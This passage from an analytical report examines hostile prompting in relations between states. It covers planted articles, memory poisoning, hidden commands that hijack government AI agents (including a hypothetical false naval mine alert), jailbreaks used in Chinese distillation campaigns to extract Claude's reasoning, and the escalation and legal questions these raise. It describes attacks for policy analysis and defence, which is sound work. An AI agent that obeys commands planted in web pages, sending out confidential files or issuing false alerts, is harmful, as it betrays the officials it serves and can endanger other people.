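The plans that Bloomberg describes rely on articles, links and blocks of text for people or machines to read, not on hidden commands. Miller's list of suspicious features is similar: many statistics, confident wording and invented chains of sources, all meant to make a page look authoritative. Project 2026 therefore counts as state-directed planting of text against foreign models, but not adversarial prompting in the strict sense.

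Some companies hide instructions for AI. Microsoft (2026) reported a growing number of promotional attacks on the memory of AI assistants, and warned that a website's "Summarize with AI" button might secretly influence what the user's assistant recommends. Assistants consult the notes in their memory in later conversations, so a planted note can affect advice long after the user has left the website. In another commercial case, Alibaba Cloud's error messages asked users' agents for identifying details. Criminals have similar opportunities, but a count of malicious web pages doesn't show who wrote them.

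Experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that the technique works in the laboratory. CAISI has also used it openly on a foreign model, when it tested agents built on DeepSeek.

Covert use by a state would be much harder to attribute. A hidden command on a ministry's website would point to the ministry, though a hacker could have put it there. To link a state to a command on an anonymous rented site, investigators would need payment records, a leaked order or chats like those from the SDA.

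A government may also prefer planting articles to hiding commands for AI models, because it can pass off a false article as an opinion or a mistake, while a hidden command is hard to explain innocently once somebody finds it. This would matter less to an intelligence service that wanted documents rather than favourable answers.

### From wrong answers to wrong actions

Suppose a transport ministry official is looking for a company to repair a railway bridge. A hostile state runs one company's website and has hidden a command there for AI models to send the ministry's inspection reports to an outside address. If the official uses a chatbot that can only write text, the worst result is a strange sentence in a summary, which the official may well ignore.

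An agent that can open the ministry's files and send email could carry out the command before the official has read anything. The attacker doesn't have to persuade a person, and gains access to material that was never on the web. The email also comes from the official's account, so in the ministry's records it would at first look as if a member of staff had sent it.

Low success rates are less reassuring for agents than for chatbots. Giving 2 per cent of readers a false answer about a village in Ukraine will hardly move public opinion, but if 2 per cent of 1,000 agents each leak a file, the attacker has 20 files and may need only one. In a military crisis, an agent's mistake could also do harm before people could correct it.

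The operator can reduce the danger by keeping confidential files from any agent that reads outside websites, or by requiring a person's approval before the agent sends anything. Both measures make the agent less useful, and people who approve dozens of routine requests a day may stop reading them. The attacker also has to guess which pages the agent will visit, though this is easier when a ministry publishes its tenders.

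Restrictions against hidden commands would not stop an agent from acting on planted content that it treats as true. Chatbots misled their users by recommending the Apollo-9, a product that did not exist. A shopping agent with a payment card might have tried to buy one.

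## How did copying AI models through prompts become a dispute between governments?

Copying AI models through prompts became a dispute between governments in 2026, after the US government took up American AI companies' complaints that Chinese competitors were secretly collecting their models' answers. The US government calls the practice theft, while the Chinese government calls it a normal part of AI development and accuses American companies of doing it too. There is substantial evidence that Chinese companies ran covert campaigns, though most of it comes from their competitors. No public evidence shows that the Chinese government directed the campaigns.

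### When does distillation become covert extraction?

AI companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models. A company whose small model is bad at algebra might have a stronger one solve 100,000 problems, throw out the solutions with mistakes, and train the small model on the rest.

Researchers also distil other companies' models openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one 2024 project, which they described in a published paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen. Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models'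 output to build competing models.

Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns to copy a model's abilities without permission. The Shanghai project was neither covert nor industrial in scale. A covert campaign must get around controls on who may use the model. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so laboratories there go through resellers who open thousands of accounts with false identities and sometimes stolen payment cards. A single prompt, such as a request for a careful data analysis, may look harmless, but the campaign becomes apparent when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of similar prompts about the same skill.

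Most of these prompts are not adversarial prompting, because the model answers them without being tricked. The laboratory instead breaks the restriction on who may have an account, and does so before it sends any prompts. The main exception is prompts designed to make the model reveal its written reasoning, which are jailbreaks. Companies hide this reasoning or show only a summary because it is better training material than the final answer alone. Anthropic reports that one laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the laboratory used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

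### Anthropic's two disclosures

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

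Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

In September, Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's was the largest it had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. That was more than nine times February's total for all three laboratories. The table gives Anthropic's totals and rough daily averages calculated from them.

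| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.AI (also called Zhipu) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

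The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume activity on all 92 days. Moonshot's total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times as high as Moonshot's. Anthropic may have picked DeepSeek's busiest fortnight, so the totals are a poor way to rank the laboratories. Anthropic gave no totals for the other two, MiniMax and SenseTime. It reported that data vendors had sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

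Some of the traffic came from the laboratories' own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, presented its replies as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks is probably affiliated with China's military, submitted surveillance camera data about a single person. Requests that DeepSeek forwarded exposed working login details for a Russian government database. The forwarding thus gave an American company sensitive data from China and Russia.

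### Did Claude help build Chinese censorship?

In its February disclosure, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to write "censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive queries" about subjects such as dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought DeepSeek was probably preparing to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

Such material would be useful to a Chinese developer because Chinese rules limit how many political questions a chatbot may refuse. The developer therefore needs many examples of acceptable responses. People can write these by hand, but a strong model can produce thousands quickly and in varied wording. If Anthropic is right about the purpose, an American model helped write training material for the deflections or reframed answers that DeepSeek's users receive.

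Anthropic published no examples and did not state how many of the 150,000 exchanges were of this kind. Its wording also leaves unclear whether Claude rewrote the questions or answered them. Given a question about why a dissident is in prison, Claude might have written a milder question about how Chinese courts work, or an acceptable answer to the original. A developer could use the answers directly to train a chatbot, while milder questions could also serve other purposes, such as checking whether a filter blocks too much. Nobody has publicly traced any text from Claude to an answer that DeepSeek gave a user.

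DeepSeek may not have needed a jailbreak for this work. Rewriting a blunt question in milder language looks like ordinary editing, and Anthropic does not mention Claude refusing. The propagandists that Anthropic and OpenAI caught had also benefited because their requests for translations and headlines looked ordinary.

### Washington takes up the complaint

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 Google made the same complaint, citing a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The US government began its public response two months later, on 22 April, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4.

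Kratsios wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information", as quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. The White House therefore considered adversarial prompting part of the problem from the start. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) called the accused "China-backed", which goes further than the memorandum, since a company can be based in China without the government backing what it does.

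The memorandum promised to share information with American companies, develop defences with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible, but it imposed no penalties. Lawfare called it "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would frighten Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's later figures support that doubt, since the campaigns it measured from May to July were much larger than those it had reported in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

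According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the Act would give the government 180 days to identify the organisations that had extracted American models and those that had supplied the fraudulent accounts. The government would also have to document any material help from foreign governments and publish a list of attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to put each attacker on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The president could also choose to freeze the attackers' assets. The article, which favours sanctions, argues that this discretion would give the United States something to bargain with.

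*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), an article published in Taiwan, reports critics' objections that the bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often, and that the government could name attackers on the word of the companies that accused them. Critics want the law to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. These changes would protect researchers who distil models openly and make it harder for Beijing to dismiss the accusations as groundless.

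The dispute escalated in July, when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a cheap model that came close to the leading American models in some evaluations. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable model. Kratsios added that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft.

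China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July by telling Washington to stop its threats and asserting that many American AI companies have distilled Chinese models (Asharq Al-Awsat, *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*, 2026). Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. AsiaOne reports that American and Chinese officials discussed the matter in Chengdu that month. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and made no concrete commitments, but was open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft of intellectual property.

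### The September advisory and China's reply

On 8 September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official accusation so far. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026) points out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that this figure had helped convince investors that a leading model could be built cheaply.

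The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they find, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make copying less worthwhile. Altering responses could also harm honest customers. A research group that sends many similar questions might look like a distiller and receive worse answers without knowing it.

China responded the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a fuller reply from the commerce ministry, which called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused the United States of double standards, and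 offered talks. The ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Kratsios had already said so. Its comparison with American companies is weaker, because Chinese developers publish many of their models with open weights, and an American company can distil those without opening false accounts. The comparison would be stronger if the ministry could show that American companies had also used fraud to reach Chinese models that were closed to them.

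Stan (2026) notes in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry did not answer any of the allegations about individual companies. Four of the companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press either. This leaves the claims about fraudulent accounts without a specific denial, though it doesn't prove the allegations.

### Talks, bills and chip controls

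The two governments kept talking, and in late September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The meeting was friendly, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved.

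The threatened penalties came more slowly. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* on 15 October that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. A week later, members of both parties proposed a milder bill directing a federal standards body to write guidance on resisting distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). In mid-November, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

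The United States tightened its controls on computing power on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect that restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres outside China. The rule is not a penalty for distillation, but it affects some of the same companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

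The companies' own defences may also have had an effect. Z.AI missed its November target for releasing its next flagship model, and a person familiar with the matter told the newspaper that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the chip rule to test improved US-China relations. Beijing had promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. As of late November, it was unclear whether Beijing would treat the chip rule as such an action.

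### How strong is the public evidence?

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, which was also true of its reports on propaganda. Anthropic also supports export controls that would slow these competitors down. In February, it argued that Chinese progress should not count as evidence that the controls had failed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on copying American models. Anthropic's interests don't make its records false, but they are a reason to have someone else check them.

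The September advisory is only a partial check, because the agencies may have relied on information from the companies. But they also named StepFun, which Anthropic's two disclosures did not mention, so they probably had other information too. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the state-run Global Times complains that the advisory provided no evidence. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies listed the American models and skills that each company had allegedly copied, but included no account records or messages.

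Some of those details are wrong or doubtful. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, so DeepSeek could hardly have copied either by mid-2025. It also could not have used them to train the original R1, which came out in January 2025, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released for anyone to use and adapt.

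A more important discrepancy concerns Kimi K3. The agencies repeated the White House's claim that Moonshot had trained it on data from Claude Fable 5. But Anthropic said in its September report that Moonshot sent most of its forwarded requests to Opus, a different Claude model. Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable that it described was by Z.AI, which gave up. Anthropic's published findings therefore do not support the accusation that led Bessent to threaten sanctions, although Moonshot could have bought Fable data from a reseller, and the agencies may know things that Anthropic didn't publish.

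Apart from the accusers' own claims, the best support for the distillation accusations comes from anonymous sources close to the Chinese companies. If safeguards against distillation did help delay Z.AI's model, Z.AI must have been relying on distillation to some extent. AsiaOne also cites two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations, who accepted that distillation had helped but disputed the American view that it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up. They credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well.

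The evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models is stronger than the evidence that their success depended on it. The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' work. But a company might send millions of requests because they are cheap and useful, even if it could manage without them. To measure the dependence, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied data and compare the results.

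### Company campaigns or state action?

The American agencies accused the Chinese government of likely knowing about the campaigns, a weaker charge than directing them. The Reuters review found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to spread AI through industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. In January 2026, for instance, eight Chinese agencies issued a policy package that included support for distillation in manufacturing.

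Beijing has known of the accusations since at least April. According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly sent it a formal message on 24 April and told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The large Alibaba campaign that Anthropic measured came after that. If the Chinese government knew about this campaign and let it continue, it shares some of the blame, though tolerating a company's campaign is different from ordering it.

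The customer requests that the laboratories forwarded are weak evidence against close state control. A government supervising the campaigns would hardly have wanted data from its police and military sent to an American company. But officials could have supported distillation in general without knowing about the forwarding.

On the public evidence, the campaigns don't count as adversarial prompting by a state. The models were foreign and some of the prompts were jailbreaks, but nobody has published an order, payment or message showing that Chinese officials directed the work. Such evidence could appear in the assessment that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require, which includes a section on help from foreign governments.

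## Could hostile prompting make conflict between states worse?

Hostile prompting could make a conflict between states worse, but mainly if the states are already in a crisis and have given AI agents the power to act. In calmer times, governments have responded to unwelcome chatbots with court orders, bans and, in the distillation dispute, threats of economic penalties. The argument that a prompt could lead to something more serious has four premises:

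1. A hostile prompt causes harm that a government cares about.
2. The government blames a rival state for it.
3. The government retaliates.
4. The rival answers in kind.

Escalation, a marked increase in the intensity of a conflict, would require all four. The process stops if the government dismisses the harm as minor, blames a company instead of a state, or only complains.

### Turkey and Grok

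Some governments take purely verbal harm very seriously. In early July 2025, soon after xAI loosened Grok's restrictions, users asked the chatbot in Turkish about political and religious figures. It replied with vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad, according to bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*. Ankara's chief prosecutor opened a criminal investigation. On 9 July, the city's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace ordered some of Grok's content blocked, which Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes as the first official censorship of Grok anywhere.

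The investigation and the block had different legal grounds. The investigation concerned insults to the president, Atatürk and religious values, which carry up to four years in prison, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). The court's order covered 50 posts on X and also cited national security and public order, as bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* reports.

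In September 2025, a Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account under Article 8/A of the country's internet law. The account was still accessible when Nazli (2025) described the ruling in *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account*. By August 2026, the authorities had not enforced the order but had blocked at least 12 more posts, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*.

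Turkey treated the insults as a matter for its own courts and the company. The transport minister said officials would talk to X and ban Grok completely if necessary, and none of these reports mentions an accusation against the United States. Turkey also uses Article 8/A routinely. The Freedom of Expression Association's *Article 8/A Sanctions* counts 1,786 decisions under it by the end of 2025. A Turkish block on "national security" grounds is therefore weak evidence that the government suspects a foreign attack.

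The case is a poor test of how rivals would behave. Turkey and the United States are NATO allies, and Nazli describes Musk as a close ally of Erdoğan. The people who questioned Grok seem to have been ordinary users, and they may not have needed a jailbreak, since xAI had already relaxed Grok's restrictions. A government that found the same insults in a hostile neighbour's chatbot during a border dispute might be quicker to suspect the neighbour.

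### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments that restricted DeepSeek in 2025 mostly cited privacy and security. On 30 January, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, after DeepSeek told it that European law did not apply. On 4 February, Australia's Department of Home Affairs instructed government bodies to remove DeepSeek from their devices, citing a security risk. Later that month, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea while the privacy regulator examined how it handled personal data, and downloads resumed in April.

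Taiwan keeps Chinese AI apps out of its government agencies. It came closer to treating a chatbot's political answers as a threat, because its National Security Bureau had also complained about pro-Beijing bias.

None of these governments gave a hostile prompt as its reason, so we can't tell from the bans how a government would react to one. But the bans show that a government can respond to a foreign chatbot at little expense and without hurting anyone. Beijing also couldn't retaliate by banning OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots, because neither company offers them in China.

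### Who sent the prompt?

Suppose one country's chatbot produces the claim that a neighbouring country's president takes bribes, and a screenshot of it spreads. A curious student, an opposition activist or an intelligence officer could have typed the question, and nobody could tell which from the wording. The chatbot company's records might include an account, an internet address and a payment. But anyone can buy an account from a reseller under a false name, as the Chinese laboratories that copied Claude did.

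The screenshot may also be fake, since anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser. An authentic screenshot can mislead too, if the user has cropped out an earlier message telling the chatbot to write satire. Asking the chatbot the same question again does not prove whether the screenshot is fake or misleading, because the chatbot's answers vary and the company may have changed the model since. Turkey could more easily establish what Grok had said because the insults were public posts on X, but most conversations with chatbots are private.

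A state might keep denying that it was behind a hostile prompt even when others are certain that it was. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, distinguish uncertainty from deniability, in which a state has arranged to be able to deny involvement even if everyone knows the truth. For example, Russia sent soldiers without insignia into Ukraine, and hardly anyone doubted where they came from. Sending a prompt is easier to deny than sending soldiers because millions of people could have written the prompt.

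Mistakes about who was responsible would matter because people respond differently to states and individuals. In a survey experiment, *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) found that Americans wanted harsher retaliation for a cyberattack by a state agency than for one by individuals. King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility* warns that a wrong accusation can itself cause diplomatic trouble. A third country that wanted two rivals to quarrel could try to provoke such an accusation by writing the prompt in one rival's language and style.

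### Do cyber operations lead to escalation?

The closest evidence on retaliation comes from research on cyber operations, such as breaking into a rival's networks to steal or destroy data. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) argues that these operations rarely lead to escalation, for four reasons.

- A government may not have a suitable cyber weapon when it wants one. It needs access to the right network and often a tool built for that target, and the defender can close the gap at any time. In 2019, the head of US Cyber Command said that its tools rarely lasted six months.
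- The damage is usually limited. A 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, attributed to Russia, cut off 225,000 customers for only a few hours.
- Using a weapon reveals it to the enemy and may cost the attacker a valuable source of intelligence.
- Governments seldom consider the damage bad enough to answer with physical force.

Cyberattacks have mostly not escalated conflicts between states. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion, but no government treated it as an act of war. Borghard and Lonergan know of only two cases in which a state used physical force in response to hackers: American drone strikes on Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli airstrike on Hamas in 2019. In both cases the targets were not states, and the wider conflict did not escalate.

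The four reasons carry over to hostile prompting unevenly:

| Reason for restraint | Jailbroken chatbot | Injected government agent |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable weapon at the right time | Weak, since anyone can try a public chatbot at once | Partly holds, since the attacker must guess what the agent will read |
| Limited damage | Holds | Depends on what the agent is allowed to do |
| Fear of losing the weapon | Weak, since prompts are cheap to replace | Partly holds, since discovery would close a useful way in |
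| Reluctance to answer with force | Holds | Probably weaker in a crisis |

A jailbreak is easier to use than a conventional cyber weapon but gives the victim less reason to retaliate. An AI agent hijacked through prompt injection could do as much damage as a conventional cyberattack, and the attacker would not have to break into a network.

Surveys suggest that the public would not demand much retaliation either. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, describes Kreps and Schneider's survey of about 1,000 people, many of whom would not support digital retaliation even for a cyberattack as damaging as an airstrike. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) cites later research in which people preferred restraint after foreign election interference but supported retaliation when a cyberattack caused casualties. Planted election claims resemble the interference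 in that research. But officials would decide whether to retaliate, often before the public knew anything.

Sukin and Hedgecock's own experiment complicates this picture. They gave 735 cadets at the US Military Academy a scenario about an attack on American forces in Somalia, in which four soldiers and eight civilians were casualties. They varied whether the attack was armed or digital, and whether Iran's army, an Iranian-backed group or a group with no known sponsor carried it out. They counted a response as escalation if it crossed a threshold, for instance by answering a cyberattack with physical force or by hitting a group's sponsor instead of the group itself.

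After a cyberattack, 40.7 per cent of the cadets chose to escalate, compared with 5.0 per cent after an armed attack. Part of this gap comes from the study's design, because a cyberattack starts low on the scale and more of the available responses therefore count as escalation. But when an Iranian-backed group used a cyberattack, 54 per cent of the cadets escalated, compared with the 43 per cent expected if they had picked responses at random. When the same group attacked with weapons, only 9 per cent escalated, compared with an expected 29 per cent.

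Responses to deniable attacks were also milder. When Iran's army was the attacker, 27 per cent of the cadets wanted to strike Iran with physical force, but only 7 per cent did when Iran had acted through a proxy. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniability makes escalation more likely but less intense. This may also apply to hostile prompting, which is very easy to deny. However, a prompt that hurt nobody would give far less reason to respond than the casualties in Somalia did.

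The main objection to the reassuring studies is that they draw mostly on peacetime. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations relieve pressure in calm periods by giving leaders an option short of violence, but can be destabilising in an acute crisis. One possible reason, according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), is that a state that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. Borghard and Lonergan themselves expect more escalation when the stakes are high, and the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* cautions policymakers against relying on cyber operations to get out of a crisis.

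### How would international law treat a hostile prompt?

International law probably would not apply to an embarrassing jailbreak, might apply to planted election claims, and would most likely apply to an attack on a government's AI agent. The two most important principles are sovereignty, which protects a state's authority over its territory and government, and non-intervention. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that non-intervention forbids one state to coerce another in matters that the other state has the right to decide for itself.

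States disagree about whether an operation can break international law just by violating sovereignty. Lawfare explains that Britain has declined to accept this as an established rule and instead relies on a broad version of non-intervention. Two governments could therefore sincerely disagree about whether the same operation was lawful.

Suppose an intelligence officer gets a foreign country's chatbot to mock that country's president and publishes the answer. This embarrasses the president but doesn't limit what he can do, so it doesn't coerce the state. It also doesn't disrupt the government's computers or public services. The country would therefore struggle to show a breach of international law, though it could prosecute the officer under an insult law like Turkey's if it caught him.

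Election claims are harder to classify. A false story about a candidate's health is meant to persuade voters, and persuasion is not usually coercion. A planted page that leads chatbots to give the wrong polling date could stop people from voting, which is much closer to coercion. According to King Stubb & Kasiva's article, disrupting an election can be unlawful if it is coercive.

The victim would also have to show that the planted text caused the harm. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates two questions: whether the harm would have happened without the conduct, and whether the link between them was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Causation would be easier to show for a false polling date than for a change of opinion. If a town's voters arrived a day late and their chatbots had all cited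 the same fake page, the link would be fairly clear, but a voter who turned against a candidate might have done so for many other reasons.

When an attacker hijacks a government's AI agent through prompt injection, the legal status of the attack depends on what the agent does. If it leaks documents, the attack resembles spying, which international law doesn't generally prohibit. If it deletes records or sends false orders, the attacker has interfered with the work of government, and states that treat sovereignty as a binding rule could call that a violation. The attack would approach a use of force only if it had serious physical consequences, such as a collision or an explosion. The attacker could hardly escape responsibility by saying that the agent made the choice, since the hidden command was meant to cause that choice.

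Partnership on AI argues that governments using AI agents also have obligations to respect other states' sovereignty and prevent cross-border harm. If a ministry's agent were hijacked and disrupted a neighbouring country's port, the ministry might therefore have to explain why it gave the agent that much power.

Domestic law may help victims less than they would expect. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that prompt injection through web pages falls into a gap in cybercrime law, because the attacker need not hack a computer or steal a password.

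All three cases also require proof that a state was responsible. A state is responsible for private people who act on its instructions or under its control, but not for citizens who merely share its aims. If a government retaliates against the wrong state with measures that would be lawful only against the responsible one, it may itself break the law.

### A hypothetical crisis

In an invented scenario, two countries, Arland and Belmar, both claim a strait, and their warships have gathered there after a collision killed two sailors. Arland's defence ministry runs an AI agent that reads shipping notices on public websites and can send alerts to naval officers. Somebody has hidden a command on one of the websites, telling any AI agent that reads the page to report that Belmar has mined the northern channel.

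At 2.10 a.m. the agent reads the page and sends the alert from the ministry's account. Arland's officers order their ships out of the northern channel and towards Belmar's patrol. Belmar's commander sees warships approaching at night without explanation and launches aircraft.

By 4 a.m., engineers in Arland have found the hidden command. It is written in Belmar's language, on a site that an anonymous customer rented. Belmar's intelligence service may have written it to disrupt Arland's navy. A nationalist in Belmar may have acted alone, or a third country may have written it to make the two fight. Arland's leaders must decide whether the false alert was the start of an attack. They choose to shut down the computers of Belmar's main port. If Belmar's government knew nothing about the command, it now sees the shutdown as an unprovoked attack and has its own reason to retaliate.

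This scenario is unlikely for several reasons. Navies check important reports against other sources, and an officer would probably ask a ship in the channel whether it had seen any mines. The attacker would also need to guess which site the agent reads and get past the model's defences. A false notice with no hidden command might work too, and then the danger would come more from trusting public websites than from prompt injection.

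Keeping people involved in military decisions, as Trump and Xi reportedly agreed to do, would not be enough to prevent this. Arland's officers themselves ordered the ships to move, but the agent had given them false information and they had little time to question it.

A crisis could make hostile prompting much more likely to lead to escalation, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that in peacetime an attempted attack has a 50 per cent chance of causing serious harm, that the victim then blames a rival state 20 per cent of the time, that it retaliates in 10 per cent of those cases, and that the rival responds in kind in 10 per cent of those. The chance that an attempted attack leads to all four is 1 in 1,000. If fear and lack of time in a crisis raise the last three figures to 60, 50 and 50 per cent, the chance rises to 7.5 per cent, which is 75 times as high, even though the prompt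 is no more powerful.

### What could prevent escalation?

Governments could agree on what evidence an accuser should publish. For a jailbreak, that might be the whole conversation, the model version, and account records that an outside expert has checked. For a hidden command, it might be a saved copy of the page and evidence linking its author to a state. Such a standard would expose many fakes and give other countries a reason to believe true accusations.

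Evidence of who carried out an attack takes time to collect and may reveal too much. Sukin and Hedgecock point out that by explaining how it identified an attacker, a victim may expose its detection methods or weaknesses it has not yet fixed. Governments may also act on much less evidence. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* notes that the US Entity List requires only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". Evidence that meets this standard may not convince a sceptical foreign government.

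The same article proposes three steps against Chinese laboratories that copy American models. The United States would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, with an exception for talks on AI safety. It would then bar American cloud companies from supplying them with computing power for training, and sanction the individuals and account resellers involved. Finally, if the copying continued, it would cut the laboratories off from nearly all dealings with Americans and threaten foreign companies that helped them. Each step would require evidence and include conditions for easing the pressure, such as a verifiable promise to stop.

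Gradual penalties give the accused a way to back down before the dispute gets worse, but they also give it time to adapt. According to the article, Chinese technology companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks of earlier listings, and China might retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Such retaliation could turn even a careful sequence of penalties into the kind of exchange it is meant to avoid.

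These penalties suit distillation better than other hostile prompting. A company can see whether suspicious traffic has stopped, but a government can't easily verify that a rival has stopped planting hidden commands. Penalties that take months to prepare would also come too late for Arland and Belmar.

Contact between governments can work much faster. Borghard and Lonergan cite a 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to discuss cyber incidents through centres created to reduce the risk of nuclear war. In the scenario, Arland could have asked Belmar about the mines before moving its ships, or warned Belmar that a false alert had caused the movement. Belmar might lie, and Arland might not believe an honest denial. Even so, Belmar's commander would learn from the call that the approaching ships were probably not attacking, which would help no matter who wrote the command.

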